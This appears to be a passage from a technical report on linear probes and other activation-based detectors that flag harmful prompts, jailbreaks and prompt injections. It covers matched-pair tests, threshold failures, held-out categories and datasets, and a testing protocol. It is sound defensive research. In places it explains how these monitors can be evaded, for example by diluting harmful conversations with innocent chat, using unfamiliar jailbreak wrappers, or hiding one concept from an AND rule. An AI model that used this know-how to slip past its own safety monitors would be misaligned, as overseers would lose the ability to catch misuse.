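| Fraud | 6 | 4 |
| Theft | 3 | 1 |

The harmful request scores two points higher in every pair, so the probe ranks all three pairs correctly. But the harmless request about malware scores higher than the harmful ones about fraud and theft. A threshold of 2 catches all three harmful requests and flags two of the harmless ones. A threshold of 5 catches two harmful requests and flags one harmless one. A threshold of 8 raises no false alarms but catches only one harmful request. Across all nine combinations of a harmful and a harmless request, the harmful one scores higher in six, for an AUROC of 0.67.

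Comparing the scores of two paired requests cancels the effect of their shared topic. In use, however, requests arrive unpaired, so the detector has to classify each one by its score alone.

Schwarz found signs of the same effect in the real scores. When he replaced each harmful request's partner with a random harmless request from the same broad category, the share of pairs that the Llama probe ranked correctly fell from 83% to 71% on average. The drop was statistically clear on four of the five models. Partners' scores therefore tend to rise and fall together, as they would if the specific topic affected both.

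The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap enough to matter at any threshold. Setting each model's threshold at its median harmful score would catch only half of the harmful requests. It would also flag 14 of the 70 harmless requests on Llama and two harmless requests on Qwen 2.5 32B.

Schwarz also chose a new threshold using some of the matched pairs and tested it on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was then 23% to 33%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Recalibration helped, but the error rate was still too high for a detector that blocks requests on its own.

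### What other probes can recover

Some of the failure comes from how these probes were built. Schwarz fitted logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network to the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations. With thresholds chosen by the same rule, these classifiers flagged at most 21% of the paired harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression on Mistral Small 24B had the highest detection rate, catching 47 of the 70 harmful requests and flagging 5 of the harmless ones.

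Logistic regression also had a higher AUROC (0.80 to 0.89) than the difference of means on all five models. The activations therefore contained useful information that the simpler method missed.

A probe similar to Fisher's discriminant did even better. Schwarz fitted it on three of the models, using about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, and it ranked all 70 pairs in the main set correctly. But with a threshold set on a separate part of the same collection, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and also flagged 16% to 26% of the harmless ones. In the data used to set the threshold, it had flagged only one in 479 harmless requests.

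On the other three sets, this probe flagged 5% to 14% of the harmless requests, but its detection rate fell to 81% to 91%. These results may be optimistic, because Schwarz chose the method for this test after seeing how well it ranked the matched pairs. The prompt format and pooling rule also changed, so the broader training data may not explain all of the improvement.

Training probes directly on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests restored AUROC to between 0.98 and 0.995 on held-out pairs from the main set, and the same probes reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two of the other sets. This is strong evidence that the distinction can be learned, but learning it may not require activations. A word-count classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations to text-based predictions gave no measurable improvement. The language models that drafted the pairs may have worded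 the harmful and harmless requests in consistently different ways.

Activations had a clearer advantage over word counts when the training data was only AdvBench and Alpaca. On the matched pairs, word-count classifiers fell to an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance, while difference-of-means probes had 0.70 to 0.86. The probes had evidently learned something beyond those word counts that helped separate the requests.

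The guarded model may also distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones better than the probe does. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. The model answered correctly 98% of the time, whereas the probe ranked 87% of those pairs correctly. The comparison favours the model because it saw both requests together, while the probe scored each one separately.

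### How far the result extends

Schwarz named this failure an "Entanglement Wall" and set the criteria for it in advance. To count as a case, a probe had to do very well on the standard test, lose more than 0.10 AUROC on the matched pairs, still rank pairs better than chance, and keep an average error above 20% after recalibration. It also had to have at least one serious problem at its original threshold, such as flagging the harmless member of more than 20% of pairs. The confidence intervals had to support each condition.

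Only the Llama probe and the two Mistral probes met all the criteria. For both Qwen probes, the average error after recalibration could plausibly have been as low as 17%, and the loss of AUROC on Qwen 2.5 32B could also have been slightly below 0.10. It is therefore uncertain how severe the problem is on the Qwen models once the threshold is recalibrated. This doubt doesn't extend to the original thresholds, at which the Qwen probes flagged 81% and 69% of the harmless partners.

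The quality of the pairs is uncertain. Only one person reviewed them, and an automated judge rated the two requests as similar in form only 72% of the time. The pairs are also synthetic, so the false-positive rates aren't estimates for real traffic, which includes much ordinary work, such as the coding sessions on which Iris Cyber Probe raised few false alarms. The rates are more relevant to people whose work regularly involves dangerous material, although even their requests may be easier to classify than those in the pairs.

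### The same probe on a new model or dataset

Thresholds can also fail when the probe ranks requests about as well as before. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moving a probe from a base model to the chat or reasoning model derived from it changed AUROC by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

False positive rates were less stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the reasoning models, up from the 29–42% reported earlier for the base models. At the same threshold on the base models, the probes caught 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

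A threshold chosen on XSTest was too high for OR-Bench. The study set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but on the base models it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which had lower scores. Schwarz's thresholds were too low for the matched pairs, so an operator can't correct for unfamiliar data by always moving the threshold in the same direction.

OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, and its decision to label some prompts harmless may be debatable. Debatable labels could explain some of the apparent false positives, but not why their number changed between models, since the prompts and labels stayed the same.

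### Checking authorization outside the prompt

An operator can't confirm from a prompt alone that its author has permission, but can check this separately. Security professionals can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for access with classifiers that block less. Anthropic considers who the applicants are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts. For users without this access, Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt work such as analyzing malware or checking whether an exploit works.

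Verification lets the operator reduce false alarms for people it has checked without relaxing the detector for everyone else. An approved user can still make illegitimate requests, and someone who takes over an approved account gains its privileges. Anthropic therefore keeps its usage policy in force, generally requires data retention to monitor for misuse, and sets security requirements for approved accounts. It aims to decide on applications within seven business days, which is too slow for someone who first applies during an attack.

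*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging requests from unverified users by their technical content instead of their topic or the user's stated intent. An operator using the framework would weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is and how technically complex the request is against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. The operator could then allow a common defensive request whose answer would add little to an attack, even if the request contains alarming words and the user offers no justification.

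## Why success on a few harm categories says little about new attacks

A detector that catches 98% of harmful prompts in each of six categories, with almost no false alarms, may still miss other kinds of harm. We can expect it to catch them only if its score depends on harm rather than on a quirk of the datasets, the test prompts were really new to it, and the six categories resemble the ones left out. Future prompts would also have to come from similar sources and use similar attack methods. An ordinary benchmark result leaves most of these assumptions untested.

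### Four kinds of novelty

A prompt can be new to a detector in four ways, and each needs its own test. In the table, the detector's training data include requests for ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) but nothing about stalking.

| What is new | Example | What researchers must hold out | What counts as one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Another ransomware request from the same dataset | Random prompts | A prompt |
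| The category | A request for help with stalking someone | A whole category | A category |
| The source or style | A ransomware request from a real user instead of a benchmark's author | A whole dataset | A dataset |
| The attack method | A ransomware request split across the functions of a program | A whole family of attacks | A family of attacks |

Fomin (2026) says in *When Benchmarks Lie* that researchers usually train and test detectors of malicious prompts on different prompts from the same datasets. Such tests cover only new prompts of a familiar kind. Mishra and colleagues tested linear probes that were nearly perfect on such prompts but much worse on reworded requests.

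A new harm category usually comes in a new dataset with its own style, so a drop in performance can be due to the category or the style.

### Six categories are six observations

A test with 1,000 harmful prompts from each of six categories measures detection within those categories precisely. If the overall detection rate is 90%, its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. But the average rate across all categories, including untested ones, is much less certain if detection rates vary widely between categories. If the standard deviation between categories is 15 points, the standard error of that average is 15/√6, or about 6 points. Testing ten times as many prompts from the same six categories would leave it at about 6 points.

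Counting successes has the same problem. Suppose a detector "covers" a category if it catches 90% of the harmful prompts there at a 1% false-positive rate, and suppose it covers all six categories in the test. If it covers a share *p* of all categories, and the six are a random draw, the chance of six successes is *p*⁶. This is 2.5% when *p* is about 0.54, so the 95% two-sided confidence interval for *p* runs from 54% to 100%. The test result is therefore consistent with a detector that fails on more than four in ten of all categories.

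One failure among the six categories would lower the bottom of the interval to 36%. Raising the bottom to 90% would take 36 categories with no failures.

Dividing the same material into more categories adds little evidence. If a researcher splits fraud into romance scams, fake invoices and investment schemes, a detector that catches one will probably catch the others, so the three results provide less evidence than three independent ones.

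Even the six results may not be independent, because researchers often compare every harmful category with the same harmless dataset. Any difference in style between that dataset and the harmful prompts can then produce all six successes. In an informal study, Maruyama and Pace computed a separate harm direction for each of seven categories from BeaverTails, always using Alpaca as the harmless set, and repeated this on copies of the language model Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in its training. All seven directions had AUROCs of about 0.9 or more, even in copies so early that the model had learned almost nothing. The AUROCs in those early copies fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, so word choice was evidently the shared cause of all seven successes.

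The 54% figure also depends on the tested categories being a random sample of those the detector will encounter, which they rarely are. Benchmarks tend to cover well-known harms for which prompts are easy to write, and the harms they leave out may be harder to detect.

Attackers choose their categories too. If a detector covers 90% of categories, an attacker who tries ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one that it doesn't cover, and can then keep using that one. This matters less when the attacker wants one particular thing, since someone who needs malware isn't helped by a detector that misses hate speech.

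### Shortcuts in the datasets

In Llorente-Saguer's study, the full stops at the end of AdvBench prompts were almost enough to distinguish them from Alpaca prompts, but the HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts didn't end in full stops. If Llorente-Saguer hadn't removed them, a detector that learned to flag final full stops would have looked almost perfect on new AdvBench prompts and caught nothing from the other two sets.

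This shortcut may not exist in every copy of the data. In the public dataset *alpaca cleaned*, most of the first few dozen instructions do end in a full stop or a question mark. A research group can create or remove such a shortcut when it prepares its files.

A detector could score well on Fomin's collection just by recognising which dataset each prompt came from. The collection contains about 105,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, from 17 datasets (counting two similar ones as one). The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as an email. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier that gave each prompt its dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the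 time.

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 14% for always naming the largest dataset. This doesn't prove that a probe trained to detect malicious prompts uses the information that identifies the dataset, but an ordinary test wouldn't penalize it for doing so.

Comparing each attack with a closely matched harmless example removes much of this advantage. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared conversations that contained a prompt injection with their "clean twins". Across six models, the standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 in the usual evaluation to 0.87 against the twins, even though its training data included the same applications.

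### How test data leak into a detector

A detector can also do well because its test prompts closely resemble its training prompts. AdvBench, for example, contains at least six slightly different wordings of a request for help with hacking into a government database. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 80% of prompts to training and 20% to testing. If one of the six lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. Researchers can prevent this overlap by grouping near-duplicates and putting each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

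Fomin's audit found that exact copies across datasets made up 10.5% of the collection. All were harmless prompts from harmless datasets. Holding out a whole dataset still leaves copies of its prompts in the training data, so the measured false-positive rates may be somewhat too low.

Leakage through the researcher's own choices is harder to spot. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe on any of them would have a true accuracy of 80%. On a test of 400 prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 layers would score about 84% on average, so reporting that result would overstate the probe's accuracy by about 4 points. In practice, probes on different layers make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Trying many thresholds, pooling rules or types of probe on the test data has the same effect.

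The choice of layer can greatly affect a probe's accuracy on unfamiliar data. When Fomin held BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, out of training, a probe on Llama's layer 31 classified 63% of it correctly, and a probe on layer 25 only 14%. An operator facing a new attack has no such results to guide the choice of layer. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer and token position by their accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the results for those models are probably slightly optimistic.

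*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* avoids the problem by choosing each probe's layer on a held-out 20% of the training data. Most layers scored close to 1.0 on that data, so the study used the layer nearest the middle of the model among those within 0.005 of the best score. This rule may not find the best layer for a new application, but it uses only information that an operator would have.

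### Holding out whole categories

The most direct way to test whether a detector covers new categories is to leave one out, build the detector from the rest, and repeat for each category. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) did this for text-to-image systems in *Keep It CALM*. They studied the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator, so their results are only indirect evidence about the activations of language models.

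They used seven categories, including violence, self-harm and hate, each with 30 words or short phrases. For each held-out category, they applied SVD to the terms from the other six and kept the leading directions as the unsafe subspace. They then measured coverage, the share of a term's squared length that lies inside the subspace, and compared the two groups:

transfer ratio = (average coverage of the held-out category) / (average coverage of the other six)

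If the subspace contained 60% of the squared length of terms from the six categories and 30% of that of terms from the held-out category, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the subspace covers the held-out category and the other six equally well. The actual ratios were uneven and far below 1, and adding more directions to the subspace did not raise them to 1.

The likely reason is that the unsafe categories have little in common geometrically. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the overlap between two unsafe categories averaged 0.028, only slightly more than the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories. Groups of dog breeds, which are closely related, had an overlap of 0.076.

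This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that 55 harm directions nearly coincided, but the methods differed. Shah and colleagues' probes all used the same harmless dataset, which makes the directions more alike. Park and colleagues applied SVD to the embeddings of the unsafe terms themselves, which also reflect everything else the words mean.

New terms from familiar categories were much easier to detect. A linear classifier that Park and colleagues trained on some of the unsafe terms caught 94.5% of the rest. This doesn't show how well it would detect new categories, because its training data included other terms from the same categories. The classifier also flagged 27% of permitted terms from subjects such as boxing, surgery and military history, compared with 3.4% of unrelated harmless terms.

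A category with low coverage may still be detectable, since its terms might project onto the subspace more than harmless ones do. But this isn't guaranteed, as in the earlier three-axis example. The result counts more against a forbidden subspace built only from harmful examples than against a probe that contrasts harmful examples with harmless ones.

Fomin tested that kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, leaving whole categories of attack out of training rather than subjects such as violence or fraud. The table compares the probe's accuracy when only the tested dataset was left out with its accuracy when the dataset's whole category was left out.

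| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections in documents, emails or tool results | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The plain harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe caught 71.1% of them when its training data included one of these two datasets. When the training data included neither, it missed more than half, even though the data still contained many jailbreaks and injections. Detection fell most for this category, which few people would have predicted because plain requests are usually the easiest to detect.

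Accuracy on jailbreaks and injections was almost the same whether the whole category or only one dataset was held out. This is somewhat encouraging, but accuracy was low in both cases. With only three categories of attack, which behaved differently, an operator has little basis for predicting what would happen with a fourth.

### Holding out whole datasets

A detector can perform poorly on prompts from a new source even if the kinds of harm are familiar. Shah and colleagues' 55 probes averaged only 65% accuracy on a test that took its harmful prompts from HarmBench and its harmless ones from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Guessing would have scored 50%, and few harmless prompts are easier to tell from harmful ones than school mathematics problems. The same experiment on the residual stream gave 60% accuracy.

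The average combines very different results from different layers. In Llama, the probes recognised HarmBench prompts well in the middle layers and poorly in the first and last ones. In Qwen2-7B, they did much worse on HarmBench overall. But each probe had very little training data, so probes trained on more might do considerably better. More generally, data from many harm categories does not replace data from many sources.

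Fomin's study had far more data. It trained a logistic regression probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset. The table compares the resulting AUROC with the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
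| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models looked equally good in cross-validation, and differences between them appeared only on the held-out datasets. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets were no better a guide to performance on new data. The Llama probe's AUROC on them was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data.

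Some of the drop may come from the way Fomin combined the results. Fomin computed the held-out AUROC from the pooled scores of many separately trained probes. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

The probe's results vary so widely between datasets that an average over 17 of them is a poor prediction for the next one. On Llama, at its default threshold, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17% of the emails in a collection from Enron, the energy company. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool results, it caught 99% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

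When Fomin held out whole datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points even on five that mix malicious and harmless prompts. The drop therefore can't be due only to the all-malicious and all-harmless datasets, which make shortcuts easy. Fomin also removed the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's dataset. If those directions carried only irrelevant style, accuracy on held-out datasets should have improved. Instead, it fell by 1.75 points overall, rising by 21 points on one set of email attacks and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

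The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the whole drop, and the experiments can't show how much of the drop is due to shortcuts.

### Directions that do transfer

Some directions work well on benchmarks that weren't used to fit them. Llorente-Saguer's directions, for example, were fitted only to AdvBench and Alpaca. The table shows their average AUROC over the 12 models.

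| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (new prompts) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The lowest AUROC for any model on HarmBench or JailbreakBench was 0.941. A detector that had only memorised AdvBench's vocabulary would probably score lower.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used a wider range of sources, with 13 benchmarks covering jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat. When they tested a malicious direction on a source left out of its training data, its AUROC was 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B. On Gemma-4-12B it was only 0.74, but it rose to 0.93 when they added an instruction to classify the request. These results are evidence that harm directions are more than artefacts of their training sets, but David and Fomin don't claim that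 their probes detect harmfulness itself.

Transfer to HarmBench and JailbreakBench is stronger evidence the more those benchmarks differ from AdvBench. JailbreakBench takes some of its behaviours from AdvBench. HarmBench is more independent. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) compared 250 AdvBench prompts with HarmBench's behaviours and found no duplicates, but some requests had related aims. In Fomin's measurements, the activations for AdvBench and HarmBench were also more similar to each other than to those for other datasets.

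As Llorente-Saguer used them, all three benchmarks consist of single English messages that openly state a harmful aim. The transfer therefore covers new prompts and, to some extent, new sources, but few new categories and no new attack methods. The harmless prompts changed even less, because those used for fitting and for one of the two comparisons came from Alpaca.

The comparison with XSTest is less reassuring than it looks. XSTest's harmless prompts sound harmful, so they should be harder to separate from harmful prompts than Alpaca's everyday instructions are, but in the table they are slightly easier. One possible explanation is that AdvBench consists of orders while XSTest consists of questions, so a direction that responded partly to orders would separate the two more easily.

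Results on HarmBench also depend on how researchers use it. Llorente-Saguer's AUROC of 0.961 comes from 200 "standard" behaviours. Fomin used all 400 text behaviours, some of which come with a passage of context, and the Llama probe caught 43% of them at its default threshold. David and Fomin report an AUROC of about 0.81 for their Llama probe on HarmBench without the added instruction. The three studies used different models, training data and probes, so the choice of behaviours is only one possible reason for the gap. Still, a detector that is said to transfer to HarmBench may be very good or mediocre.

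### New attack methods

A new attack method can defeat a detector even if it was trained on the category and style of the request. Detectors that don't use activations can fail this way too. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 27% of prompt injections hidden in other material, which it wasn't designed to detect. The activation probe caught 67% of those injections, but it had been trained on other datasets of the same kind. It also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for Llama Guard.

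Researchers can test a detector on a family of attacks left out of its training data, and can replay recorded attacks against a new detector, as the developers of Iris Cyber Probe did. Both tests cover only methods that someone has already recorded. Attackers can evade a detector by optimising inputs against it, so no result on a fixed set of attacks puts an upper limit on the risk from attackers who adapt.

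## Improving and testing detectors on unfamiliar prompts

In experiments, probes have improved with more labelled training examples, a design suited to the amount of data, or a few added examples from the setting where the probe will run. Training on matched pairs also helped, restoring the AUROC of Schwarz's probes. But the gains came mostly on test prompts that resembled the training examples, so they don't show how a detector will handle a new attack.

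### More labels and larger models

Public safety datasets are too easy to show how many labels a probe needs. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that a word-count classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.70 on each of 14 public safety datasets. On half of them, a probe trained on 32 labels reached 0.90. Wu and Wei therefore built six harder datasets on truth judgement, sycophancy, policy violations, general harm, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

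All six datasets consist of minimal pairs, whose texts are identical except for the part that decides the label. In one general-harm pair, the harmful request asks which printer produces passable "twenty pound" notes and the harmless one asks about "stage money" notes. Claude wrote these pairs from public red-team requests. A running count tracked words that appeared mostly in harmful or mostly in harmless requests, so that later pairs could even them out. The jailbreak dataset places both requests of a pair in the same wrapper, such as a role-play template, so a detector can't infer the label from the wrapper alone.

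Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 32 to one million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. Two formulas describe the results. The size law gives the error floor, the lowest error that a probe on a model with *N* billion parameters approaches as labels are added:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^(−*α*)

The label law gives the error with *D* labels:

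*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + [0.5 − *E*(*N*)] × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards the floor. The fraction at the end of the formula is the share of that drop that remains, and it shrinks faster for larger models. Researchers have to fit the constants *A*, *α* and *B* for each task, model family and probe design.

In the truth task, the probe separates true statements from false ones. For Anthropic's all-layer probe design on the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.15, *α* is 0.22 and *B* is 3,400 on this task. A model with 7 billion parameters then has an error floor of 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098. With 1,000 labels, the fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × √7), or 0.56, and the error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56, or about 0.32.

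| Labels | Share of the distance still to cover | Predicted error | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

After about 100,000 labels, more data barely reduces the error, and only a larger model or a different probe could reduce it much further. Each doubling of model size cuts the error that would remain with unlimited data by 14%.

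The real 7B model did somewhat worse than the formulas predicted. It needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, compared with a prediction of fewer than 9,000, and it never quite reached 0.10. The formulas are so far better suited to rough planning than to exact forecasts.

### What the harm and jailbreak tasks showed

The truth task only illustrates the formulas, because judging facts is different from detecting harm. The table shows the measured number of labels that the same probe design needed on the general-harm and jailbreak tasks.

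| Qwen2.5 model | General harm, error of 0.10 | General harm, error of 0.05 | Jailbreaks, error of 0.15 | Jailbreaks, error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 560,000 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| 7B | 920 | 19,000 | 61,000 | Not reached |
| 14B | 460 | 5,500 | 12,000 | 96,000 |
| 32B | 350 | 2,300 | 4,200 | 29,000 |
| 72B | 120 | 790 | 1,400 | 20,000 |

The jailbreak wrappers made the task much harder. On the 72B model, reaching an error of 0.10 took about 170 times as many labels with wrappers as without them, although the two datasets use largely the same requests. No model reached an error of 0.05 on jailbreaks, even with a million labels.

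The label law fitted general harm less well than most other tasks, with errors of up to 0.12, because the measured error fell more gradually than the formula allows. Some of the remaining error may also come from the labels. An automated check flagged about 5% of the general-harm pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs in the data.

Fitting the laws to a family's smaller models did help predict the error of the next larger one. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models already tested. The laws can also help a developer choose a probe. On the truth task with Qwen2.5-32B, a simple last-token probe did better with little data, but the all-layer design overtook it at about 9,100 labels, compared with the 9,300 that the laws had predicted.

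An operator would normally monitor a chat model, not a base model, and the constants in the formulas change with further training. On the truth task, last-token probes had lower errors on the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models than on the base models at every size, so the base-model formulas overestimated the errors.

### Why the laws don't forecast new attacks

Wu and Wei kept each request pair entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, but drew the wrappers for both sets from the same pool of 261. Their test jailbreaks therefore combine new requests with familiar wrappers, and the error floor applies to a probe trained on many examples of the same kinds of jailbreak. The error could level off much higher for a wrapper unlike any of the 261, and more examples of the old wrappers might not lower it.

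Fitting the laws to a new attack would require labelled examples of that attack, which developers don't have before it appears. They also can't safely reuse the constants from another task, since *B* was 111 for prompt injection and 3,427 for truth judgement with the same probe design and model family.

### A few examples from the target setting

A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run can improve it a lot. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations on about 8,000 synthetic examples, then tested them on six quite different datasets, including medical records, tool use and multilingual red-teaming. In a LessWrong post about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it rose above 0.97, which was higher than a 70-billion-parameter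 Llama model scored when prompted to do the same task.

A probe trained on the synthetic data and then on target examples did better than one trained only on the target examples, even with 256 of them. The comparison with text classifiers is less fair, because the classifiers didn't get the same extra training.

Half of the added examples were high-stakes. A hospital that introduces a chatbot could collect such a sample fairly easily, but the developer of a misuse detector would need 16 examples of the harm for a balanced set of 32. The developer can't collect examples of a new attack until someone has used it and someone else has noticed. The method therefore works well for adapting a probe to a new group of users and for responding quickly to a known attack, but it can't prepare a probe for an unknown one.

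Before the extra training, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best text classifier. Single words caused some of the errors. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency" exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed that word. The probe could also miss a request to harass people when it followed an ordinary travel question. Examples from the target setting would correct such mistakes only if they included similar cases.

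McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with text classifiers. They sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a classifier, then averaged the two scores. Using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier on 40% of conversations worked about as well as using it alone on all of them. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic that is almost entirely harmless, the median conversation is an ordinary one, so an operator would have to send the classifier conversations from a different range of scores.

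### Rules built from concept detectors

A developer may be able to cover a new kind of harm by combining concepts that a detector already recognises. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect 23 concepts in a model's activations, including threats, taxation, payment tools and building trust. They then wrote rules that combine these concepts. The rule for tax scams, for example, is "threaten AND taxation", so a question about tax law should trigger only the taxation concept and raise no alarm.

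Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the network using 300 short texts per concept. They asked the guarded model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and recorded its activations as it wrote. During a conversation, the network scores the tokens for all 23 concepts, and a rule raises an alarm once every concept it requires has appeared. Adding a rule requires new texts and retraining only if the rule uses a new concept.

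The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams, with Mistral-7B as the guarded model. The rules had an average AUROC of 0.99 and flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse had an average AUROC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. The concepts, trained only on English text, also worked in Spanish and Mandarin on the four kinds of misuse tested.

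These averages make the false-positive rates look more certain than they are. Another experiment in the paper, using the same source of activations, found rates of 9% for racist content and 14% for e-commerce scams. The rules also flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, but only 0.8% from a collection of everyday dialogues. One possible reason for the 8.8% rate is that an ordinary conversation can trigger any of the nine rules. If each rule had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 8.6%.

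These results don't show that the rules cover unforeseen harms. Rozenfeld and colleagues chose the concepts and wrote the rules for the same nine kinds of misuse that they tested. GPT-4.1 generated both the concept texts and the test conversations, and the researchers set thresholds using other conversations of the same kinds. They also built a tool that generates concepts and rules from a written description of a violation. Its rules detected 97% of the political-risk examples in an outside benchmark and an average of 94.5% of the hate speech in ToxiGen, but someone has to describe the harm first.

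When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful conversations with innocent chat, the rules still caught more than 85% in every category. A prompted GPT-4 caught only 12% to 15% in two categories. But a rule that joins concepts with AND fails if the detector misses any of them, so an attacker needs to hide only one. The researchers leave such attacks to future work.

### A protocol for testing detectors

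A developer testing a detector on unfamiliar prompts has to keep those prompts out of every earlier decision. The developer could run the test in six steps.

1. Divide the data before training. Hold out whole categories of harm, whole sources, whole families of attack and the most recent months, and report each test separately. Take at least some categories from several sources, to separate the effect of a new category from that of a new source. With Wu and Wei's jailbreaks, this step would mean holding out a whole type of wrapper, such as every role-play persona. The time split matters because attacks spread. If a new jailbreak appears in June, a random split puts some copies in training and others in the test, whereas training only on data up to May shows how the detector would have done when the jailbreak was new.

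2. Fix the layer, the pooling rule and the threshold using data that includes none of the held-out groups, then run the test once. An operator facing a new attack would also have to rely on choices made beforehand. AUROC is still worth reporting alongside the results at the fixed threshold. If the detector misses a new attack but AUROC is high, a new threshold may help. If AUROC is low too, the detector needs different training data or a different design.

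3. Measure false positives on matched harmless requests and on real traffic, and don't average the two. Matched requests show whether the detector can separate a harmful action from a legitimate one on the same topic, while real traffic shows how many alarms the operator will have to handle. Every jailbreak template in the test should also contain harmless requests, or a detector could score well by recognising the template. Real traffic is much less useful for measuring missed harm. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reading 10,000 unflagged conversations will turn up about one harmful example even if the detector misses them all. The detection rate therefore has to come from known harmful examples.

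4. Run text classifiers on the same prompts at the same false-positive rate, including a sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples as the probe, to check that the activations add something. Compare the detector with the guarded model's own refusals too, and report its detection rate separately for the harmful requests that the model answers, since catching those matters most.

5. Report the number of prompts and errors in every group, so that readers can calculate confidence limits, and give the result for the worst category as well as the average. The worst result needs some care when the groups are small. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts in each of 20 categories, and the test has 20 prompts per category. Chance alone gives a 59% probability that at least one category will show a detection rate of 75% or less. A developer should retest the worst category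 on new prompts before concluding that the detector is weak there.

6. Finish with adaptive red-teaming of the complete system. The attackers should see whether each attempt triggered an alarm and have time to revise it. This step comes last because any later change to the detector could open new weaknesses or close old ones.

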